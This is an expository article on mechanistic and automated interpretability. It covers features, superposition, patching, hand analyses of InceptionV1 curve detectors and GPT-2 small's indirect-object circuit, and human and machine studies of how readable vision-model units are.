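# Automated interpretability: how fast the parts of a neural network can be understood

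## What it means to understand a part of a neural network, and what "faster" could mean

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers design a training procedure that automatically adjusts the weights, little by little, until the network does well on a great many examples. In almost all cases, they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms by splitting a network into parts and working out what each part does. Automated interpretability gives some of that work to software, including other language models. The network under study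 is called the subject model, and a language model that writes explanations of its parts is called an explainer model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights are like the program's instructions, and the numbers the network computes as it runs are like the contents of memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight means little on its own, because it only sets how strongly one internal number affects another. So researchers have to divide the internal numbers into pieces that they can understand separately.

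### Layers, neurons, attention heads and features

A network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. Most current language models are transformers, which have a separate list for each token (usually a word or piece of a word) and update all the lists at every layer. For example, a good model continues the text "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The list for "is" starts out representing little more than that word, and by the final layer it holds a prediction of the next word.

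Attention heads and neurons do much of the updating. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In the example, a head can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model needs it. A neuron works on one position at a time. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function that typically suppresses negative values. The output, a single number, is the neuron's activation. A neuron might activate strongly on country names and barely at all elsewhere. In many recent models, activations can also be negative, and some researchers then treat a neuron's positive and negative sides, called its poles, as separate units.

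A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one and one part of another, or in the simplest case a single neuron. A well-known example is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, reported in Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). The researchers found features for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake near it, and they could change the model's responses by strengthening or suppressing a feature. The definition of a feature is still loose. Olah wants it to include a "car detector" but exclude an arbitrary "car and cat detector", and concedes that no wording yet does this well.

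Researchers often look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes a layer's activations, rewrites them as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. They hope each entry will stand for one feature. One sparse autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 has 16 million entries. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The rebuilt activations had therefore lost a good part of the information the model uses.

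A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out one task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In this circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons to look for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A component here is any of these units, from a single neuron to a whole circuit. An explanation is a description in words of what a component responds to or does.

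### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes a network harder to understand. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to understand. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

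Polysemanticity is something researchers observe; superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. It proposes that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can occur, using networks small enough to check completely. Their networks had to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

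h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network was given five features, but h had room for only two numbers. When the features were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, as overlapping directions.

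Rarity matters because features that share a space can be misread when they occur together. Suppose five features are assigned directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two read −0.81. An offset of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes every false reading and leaves 0.69 of the true one. If two features that are not neighbours are present together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and the two real ones read only 0.19 each, so only the absent feature remains after the offset and ReLU. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same error with concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together may be read as "apple". When features seldom occur together, these errors are rare enough that the extra storage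 is worth having.

Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition nevertheless became the accepted explanation for polysemanticity, and it is the main argument for sparse autoencoders. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) still describe polysemanticity as a key barrier to interpreting language models. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong diagnosis, including for the example he had helped to publish in *Zoom In*.

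### Four strengths of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a neuron may mean that they have a label for what activates it, can predict its activation on new inputs, know what changes when they alter it, or know how the weights produce its behaviour. A curve detector in an early layer of InceptionV1 can illustrate all four meanings.

Researchers label the neuron by looking at the photographs that activate it most. For the curve detector, these reliably contain curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Such labels are quick to produce but easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which people found plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

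A label can be tested by using it to predict when the neuron will respond. If the neuron detects curves in one orientation, it should respond to drawn curves as well as photographed ones, but not to straight lines or sharp corners. Olah and colleagues made such images, varying orientation, curvature and background, and the neuron responded as predicted. When they rotated photographs that activated it, its activation gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. Projects that work with thousands of components reduce this kind of test to an explanation score, which measures how well an explanation predicts a component's activations. A component with a good result may still also respond to something rare that no test image contained, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge for their own neuron.

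A causal account requires intervening on the neuron's input or on the neuron itself. To find what activates a neuron, researchers can start from an image and adjust it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. For curve detectors, this reliably produces a picture of curves, and everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. To find what the neuron affects, they can change the neuron itself and observe the rest of the network. Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another input.

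A pair of prompts from Sharkey and colleagues, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", shows how the two differ. Suppose one component of the model, A, carries the country and another, B, carries the fact that the answer should be a city. The researcher runs the France prompt and intervenes on one component at a time. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Intervention on the France prompt | "Paris" | "Rome" | Words that are not cities |
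|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Ablate A | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Ablate B | 35% | 1% | 62% |
| Patch A from the Italy prompt | 2% | 88% | 5% |
| Patch B from the Italy prompt | 90% | 1% | 5% |

Ablating A damages the answer, which shows that A matters but not what information it carries. Patching A changes the answer from Paris to Rome, so A carries the country. Patching B changes nothing because B has the same activation on both prompts, so a researcher who relied on this pair of prompts alone would miss it. Ablation does show that B matters, but setting a part to zero may put the network in a state that never arose in training, and the network may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the part's normal function.

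Olah and colleagues found from the connections between neurons that later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detector in the expected way. Ablating the detector and checking whether the circle neurons respond less strongly would test the same claim by intervention.

The weights give the most detailed account. The curve detector draws mainly on simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, each connected to it by a five-by-five grid of weights. Where the earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along the shape of the curve, so the neuron activates more when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce its activation. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand to match this description, and the handmade version closely imitated the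 original. They still could not say what many of the smaller weights were for.

These strengths need not be reached in order, since ablation can show that a neuron matters before anyone has a label for it. The effort does not always increase in that order either. Olah and colleagues found that for abstract neurons, such as one that detects dog heads from any angle, artificial test images were laborious to make, but arguments from the weights were still easy to apply.

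### Four measures of speed

"Faster" can mean explaining more components per day, reaching one correct explanation sooner, spending fewer human hours, or using less money and computing. A method can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher needs four hours to explain a neuron properly and explains two a day. An explainer model labels 10,000 neurons overnight for ten cents each, and 40% of the labels are correct. The number of components labelled per day has risen 5,000-fold, and each correct label has cost 25 cents. The researcher then needs to understand one particular neuron. Checking its label takes an hour, and in 60% of cases the label is wrong and the researcher still has to do the four hours of work. The expected time is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 hours, a saving of 15%. If the check took two hours, the average would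 rise to 4.4 hours and the labels would have slowed the researcher down. The value of a cheap explanation therefore depends heavily on how quickly and easily someone can tell whether it is right. Sharkey and colleagues report that validation takes so much time and mental labour that researchers have long done too little of it.

Patching involves a similar trade-off. Each intervention typically requires a new run of the model, which takes too much computing when there are millions of components to test. Attribution patching saves much of that computing by estimating all the effects together from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a very small change in each activation. It assumes that a large change would have a proportional effect. This assumption can fail because a neuron at zero may not respond to a small change but respond strongly to a large one. A researcher who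 follows up a wrong estimate loses hours of work.

Automation can also improve some measures of speed without improving others, because it can run in parallel. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses, runs and interprets its own experiments on a subject model, whereas a single-purpose tool does one step of the work, such as writing labels. A hundred agents working in parallel finish a hundred times as many neurons per day as one agent, at a hundred times the cost, but the wait for any one neuron stays the same. If each agent takes all night to answer a question that an expert could settle in an hour, the answer takes longer to arrive, even though it requires almost no human time.

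Counts per day also depend on what counts as one component. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a tool that breaks a neuron's explanation into single testable conditions, groups similar ones into clusters, and treats each cluster as a separate thing to interpret. In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the tool without its refinement step found about five clusters per neuron. The same day's work could therefore be counted as one neuron or five meanings, and reading the two poles separately doubles the number of units again. With sparse autoencoders, the total number of features is unknown. Axios reported that Anthropic's researchers had found millions of features in Claude Sonnet and had no estimate of how many remained. Finding them all might take more computing than training the model did.

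## Records of analysis by hand: the skill and the time it took

In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Neel Nanda described the core of mechanistic interpretability as understanding one finished network, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought it would be reasonably useful if a team could spend two years searching one system for signs of misaligned goals, and more useful if it could tell in a day whether a system is deceptive.

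Judging how far the field has cut analysis time from years towards days requires knowing how long the work took by hand. Much of the evidence comes from a few published analyses. Like case reports in medicine, each is a detailed account of a single case, written by the people who chose and handled it. Two are especially detailed. A team at OpenAI studied the vision network InceptionV1, and a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence.

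### Neurons in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues based their view that most neurons are understandable on thousands of hours of studying individual ones. Olah began trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018 and built several tools to do this. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to more neurons and larger circuits, Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons, and several members of the group wrote shared software. They published with six authors in March 2020, roughly two years after Olah began, but did not report how many hours any one neuron took.

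They spread that time very unevenly. Olah wanted to think at least briefly about every neuron in the network. He sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as those for lines at different angles or contrasts between colours. For each neuron, he considered the photographs that activated it, an artificial image optimised to activate it, and its connections to the layers before and after. He spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons, and he thought some of the families were real groupings and others merely convenient. Even so, a short look could correct the automatic labels of the time, which gave the visual concept each neuron correlated with most. One neuron was labelled "cat" but appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

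The ten curve detectors in one layer were at the other extreme. The team expected to understand them in a week but spent months. They recognised what the neurons did at first glance, then spent much of the remaining time ruling out other explanations. For example, the photographs that activated one detector most strongly included many clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team worked out which parts of each photograph contributed to the activation and found that they were the curves. To test whether the neuron responded to any shape at the right angle, the team drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from sharp corners to smooth curves. The activation grew as the shapes became rounder.

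Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, images without curves, and curves facing the wrong way. His sorting matched the activations well, but the neuron also responded to many images where he had seen no curve. The team analysed these images and found faint curves he had missed in many of them. After hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real.

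### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule produces it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) carry out something like this rule. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

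At each position, an attention head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones. It sets the shares by comparing a list of numbers computed at its own position (the query) with a list computed at each position it can attend to (the key). It then copies information, called the value, from those positions in proportion to their shares. To explain a head, the team therefore had to find out where it attends, why it attends there and what it copies.

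They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" as the next word minus its score for "John", before it converts the scores (logits) into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 generated sentences. In a single sentence, a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John".

The main experiment used a refined form of patching called path patching. The team wrote comparison sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which have no single right answer. They then took one head's output on the comparison sentence and fed it into one chosen part of the model, while the other heads kept their outputs from the original sentence. If the logit difference fell, the head had been directly supplying that part with information it needed. Ordinary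 patching would also have counted effects that passed through other heads. The team worked backwards from the model's output, each time looking for the heads that supplied the ones they had just found.

| Step | Class of head | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| 1 | Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lowers the score of the name it attends to |
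| 2 | S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| 3 | Duplicate token | 2 | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| 3 | Induction | 2 | At the second "John", attends to "and", the word after the first, and also passes on the position |
| 4 | Previous token | 2 | At "and", records that the word before it was "John" |
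| 5 | Backup name mover | 8 | Helps to supply the name if the name movers stop working |

These add up to 23 heads. The published circuit has 26, because it includes three more of the duplicate-token and induction kinds.

The team began by patching the direct path from every head to the output. Patching three of the heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and these gave an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. The team guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. Across 500 examples, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's score. They also calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended to one name alone. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit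 difference, and the same tests showed that these heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

The team next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads could have been passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid, so the team built sets of sentences that preserved one signal and reversed the other. Both signals had an effect, but the effect of position was larger.

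The four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so they had to get it from earlier heads. Path patching into their values identified four candidates. Two of these, the duplicate-token heads, attended from the second "John" to the first. On sequences of random tokens, they also attended strongly to any earlier copy of the current token. The other two attended to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns, predicting B after the sequence A, B, A. Induction heads depend on others that record the preceding word, and the team found two of those by patching into the induction heads' keys. The team then altered the position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads. This caused at least 88% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads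 had caused. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

To check whether they had missed anything, the team removed all three name movers at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the name movers' role. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers, though only four had closely resembled name movers before the removal.

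### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the explanation as a whole. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the three-name sentences, and the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. The circuit alone therefore kept 87% of the model's performance. But if a model has two mechanisms that each do the job, a circuit containing only one of them would also score well. So the team removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the model M, and measured the gap in average logit difference, F:

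|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A complete circuit should keep this gap small for every K. The gap was small when the team chose K at random or removed a whole class. But it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when they searched for a K that would make it large, so the circuit was missing something the model could use. A simpler version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the published circuit, but failed the completeness tests more easily. The explanation covered only attention heads, yet the model could no longer do the task when the team removed the neurons in every layer after the first.

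The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team added a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead brought the figure to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough by itself to cause the errors. One member of the team needed about an hour of thought to find such examples. The team acknowledged that, with enough effort, someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

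### The steps of the skill

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the result. He has supervised more than 20 papers and finds that junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a clear hypothesis when they should still be exploring. In his experience, exploration often takes more than half of a project.

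Exploring mostly means looking at the same component in many ways until a pattern appears. He advises beginners to make a new plot every few minutes when the experiments are quick enough. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 puzzled Olah and colleagues at first because it matched nothing they would have guessed. The neurons respond to fine texture on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. This helps the network find the edges of objects, since the background of a photograph is often out of focus.

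When a pattern appears, the researcher needs to think of other explanations that could also account for it. Clocks and curves were rival explanations of this kind, as were names and positions for the S-inhibition heads. Nanda warns beginners that the most likely explanation of something mysterious is one they have not thought of yet.

The next step is to find an experiment for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. Nanda assumes one hypothesis is true, works out what else would then have to be true, and looks for a consequence he can test. A good experiment also has to be practical, and small details of its design can decide the result. In an early version of the GPT-2 work, the team removed heads by replacing their activations with the average over ordinary examples of the task. Removing the duplicate-token and induction heads then seemed to have almost no effect. But one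 name occurs twice in every example, so the average still indicated that there was a duplicate. The team fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names. If they had trusted the early result, they could have dismissed heads that the model relies on.

Researchers also need to look for counterexamples. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on random samples of sentences, and it preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) reports a more thorough test, on all 9 million sentences that fit one group of the original templates and names. The model failed on a considerable share of the names, including "Lisa". A search like this takes little human time once someone has thought of doing it.

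Other counterexamples appear only outside the chosen task. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers limit the damage when the model is wrong. *Copy Suppression* examines one of those heads across general text and finds a broader role, which is to lower a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect, and it took a separate paper on just one of the model's 144 heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) studies every head in the model and estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. A head's name in the circuit may therefore describe only part of what it does.

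Deciding when to stop depends partly on time. Nanda tells beginners to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to consider dropping a larger project after two days without learning anything new. In another essay, *My Research Process*, he also warns that someone who switches constantly will learn nothing. It is harder to know when an explanation is good enough. Wang and colleagues left out checks on the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads "due to time constraints". The team that studied curve detectors went much further, split the work into three papers, and still thought a complete account would fill a book.

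### How people learn it

Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, which means learning linear algebra, writing a small transformer themselves and practising standard techniques such as patching. For the next two to four weeks they should do small throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well. On this schedule, someone who already knows some programming and machine learning could attempt serious research within about two months.

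He orders the skills by how soon learners find out whether they did well. They find out within minutes or hours when writing and debugging an experiment, within days when learning concepts or writing up results, and within weeks when deciding which experiment to do next. Research ideas take months to judge, so he advises beginners to borrow their early ideas from a mentor or a published paper.

Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a set of teaching notes, lists Kevin Wang, first author on the GPT-2 circuit paper, as a Harvard freshman. He did the work at Redwood Research alongside more experienced colleagues. His case suggests that someone can learn the techniques quickly with good mentors, but it does not show that a beginner could have chosen the problem or designed the tests alone.

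### The workbench

Researchers now do much of this work with general software that removes routine delays. Nanda considers fast feedback and flexible tools essential for exploration, because a researcher who waits an hour for each plot will try far fewer ideas.

TransformerLens is a programming library for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs. Nanda wrote its first version, then called EasyTransformer, and the Redwood team used and extended it for their study. Without such a library, researchers have to find where each model's code computes an activation and write their own code to record or replace it. The documentation now includes a demonstration that works through the indirect-object task, with code that users can adapt to other tasks and models. A newcomer can repeat some of the experiments without building the tools first. Other programs have since recovered parts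 of the circuit automatically. Nanda recommends TransformerLens mainly for models of up to nine billion parameters and suggests another library, nnsight, for larger ones.

The website Neuronpedia removes another delay by collecting the examples on which a component activates. Each feature has its own page. The page for one feature, from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small's third attention layer, shows the explanation "people's names", written by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, a list of similar features, and the autoencoder's settings. The page's data come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Without the site, a researcher would have to run the model on all that text before seeing any examples.

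Looking up a feature takes seconds, but checking its explanation can take much longer. The autoencoder for that layer has 24,576 features. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes checks by hand on the first 30 features in each of the model's 12 layers, 360 in all. Most of the features that ever became active were interpretable, often more than 80% in a layer. Each check was a quick judgement of whether the feature made sense, based on much less evidence than there was for each curve detector.

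### Gaps in the record

These accounts give a rough sense of scale, but not a reliable number of hours per component. The InceptionV1 team reported thousands of hours in total and months for one family. Wang and colleagues gave no total, and the hour spent finding confusing sentences is one of the few durations anyone on that project reported. Even the number of components depends on the team's choices. An earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counted 28 heads in the circuit, two more than the final paper.

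The records also omit failed attempts, because researchers seldom publish them. Suppose a researcher abandons three two-week attempts for every eight-week project that succeeds. Readers of the paper see eight weeks of work, but the explanation took fourteen. Nanda expects many projects to be abandoned, and his rule of dropping most of them after a sprint increases the share of work that goes unreported. Published explanations can also turn out to be wrong or incomplete, as with the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, which Cammarata now reads differently. The original record doesn't include the time needed to find and correct such mistakes.

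The choice of tasks probably makes analysis by hand look easier than it usually is. Wang and colleagues chose theirs partly because a simple rule solves it, and they compared this to searching under a streetlight. Researchers still use the task for similar reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier work offers a comparison. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right in that study. This need not contradict the earlier 99.3%, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both.

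Even on this task, the logit difference varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%. The Redwood team could not explain why, though they suspected that different sentence templates used slightly different circuits. In a first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these did not attend to either name.

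## Controlled tests of how well and how quickly people read components

The people who analysed networks by hand chose their own components and judged their own explanations. In controlled tests, experimenters usually pick components at random, show them to people with no stake in the result, and score the answers against the network's measured activations. This makes the results easier to compare and trust. But participants can show only a shallow understanding, because they spend seconds on each component, while the curve detector team spent months.

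### Choosing between two photographs

Most of this work uses a task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The task tests units, which here are channels of a vision network. A channel is the same neuron applied at every position in the image, with its activations averaged. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of a screen, and nine from the opposite extreme of activation on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time.

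If the first nine images all contain stripes and the other nine are plain, a participant shown new photographs of a zebra and a white plate should pick the zebra. Participants don't need to know what a neural network is, and the experimenters told lay participants only that a computer program had favourite images.

The team wanted to know whether synthetic images optimised to activate a unit, like those made for the curve detectors, help people more than photographs do. Photographs of birds might activate a unit because of the feathers, the beaks or the sky, and a synthetic image should show which. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with vision networks judged 45 units from InceptionV1. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds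 faster with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, confirmed that photographs were more useful. The performance of the ten experts and the 13 lay participants did not differ significantly. Learning to analyse a network takes months, so a task that beginners do as well as experts probably tests very little of that skill. Borowski and colleagues admit that participants' correct choices often surprised them, because they could not see what the right photograph had in common with the reference images.

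### Predicting the effect of a change

A person might recognise the kind of photograph a unit responds to without knowing which part of it matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify that part. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit detects dog faces, for example, covering the face should lower the activation much more than covering the grass.

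The team recruited online workers, 50 for each type of reference image, and used units from nine layers of InceptionV1. This table compares the results with those of the first experiment on choosing photographs.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

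A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference it makes to people's predictions:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, the photographs raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points in the first task and only six or seven in the second. The synthetic images helped no more in the second task, although they were supposed to be good at showing causes. A participant could have scored 63% without any reference images by always choosing the copy in which the main object was uncovered.

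Carelessness does not explain the low scores. Workers took roughly four to nine seconds per question, and longer when they had reference images to study. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored at most six points higher than the workers. But the square patches were all the same size, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. A more precise intervention might have shown that people understood more.

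### Whether larger models are easier to read

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, a larger network might need less of it and have clearer neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine vision models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a model with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and the team kept the 76,000 answers that passed its quality checks.

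With photographs as reference images, people answered about 80% of questions correctly for every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to understand. The team recorded response times, and the pace can also be roughly estimated from pay. Participants received $2.79 for around 50 questions, at a target of $15 an hour, which implies about 13 seconds per question, including time for instructions.

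These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which both new photographs are extreme cases. For two of the models, the team repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The new photographs still activated the unit very strongly, since only about 13,000 of the roughly 1.28 million training photographs would activate it more. The harder task would have been unfair if the strongest photographs formed a separate group, but the team found that activations tapered off smoothly. People who could recognise the images that most activate a unit therefore knew little about how it responds to others. Units that were clear in the easy version did not reliably stay clear in the harder one.

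### Right answers without understanding

A participant can also choose correctly without knowing what activates the unit. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the participant can pick the other by elimination. Some of Borowski's participants reported using this strategy.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much it helps by repeating the task for two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. In the original study they had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look clearer. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline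 for ResNet-50 and more than 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, so the order reverses. The earlier finding that size makes little difference rests on similarly small gaps, and the baselines of the other seven models are unknown.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks in which elimination does not help. Participants studied the photographs that most strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps marking where it was active. They then saw a new photograph and, depending on the task, either clicked where they thought the feature would be active or described the feature in their own words. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 participants.

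A standard model trained on labelled photographs was the clearest of the six, scoring 86 on the clicking task. Four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and people agreed less about what their features meant. One of these, DINOv2, had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's. Researchers who rely on feeling that they understand a feature could therefore be badly misled.

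Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to read. The comparison covered only six models, so this pattern could have other causes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable relationship of this kind when they compared individual units.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. The 2023 study estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by comparing images.

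The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For each new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity s to each set and takes the difference:

D(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the right answer, q⁺, with the wrong one, q⁻:

p = σ(α[D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)])

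The function σ turns the result into a probability p, and α sets how quickly p moves away from one half. The researchers chose α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 versions of the task.

Suppose the zebra in the earlier example has an average similarity of 0.6 to the striped images and 0.3 to the plain ones, so its D is 0.3. If the plate's similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, its D is −0.1. The zebra's D is 0.4 higher, so the program favours the right answer.

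The scores followed the human results closely. Their correlation with people's accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82 across units, because only about 30 people had judged each unit and so chance affects the human scores too.

They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. In each of two models, they chose the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest, with a correlation of 0.85. This is stronger evidence than a match with old data. By contrast, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared other automatic measures of explanations with human results and found that the measures did not reflect what helps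 people.

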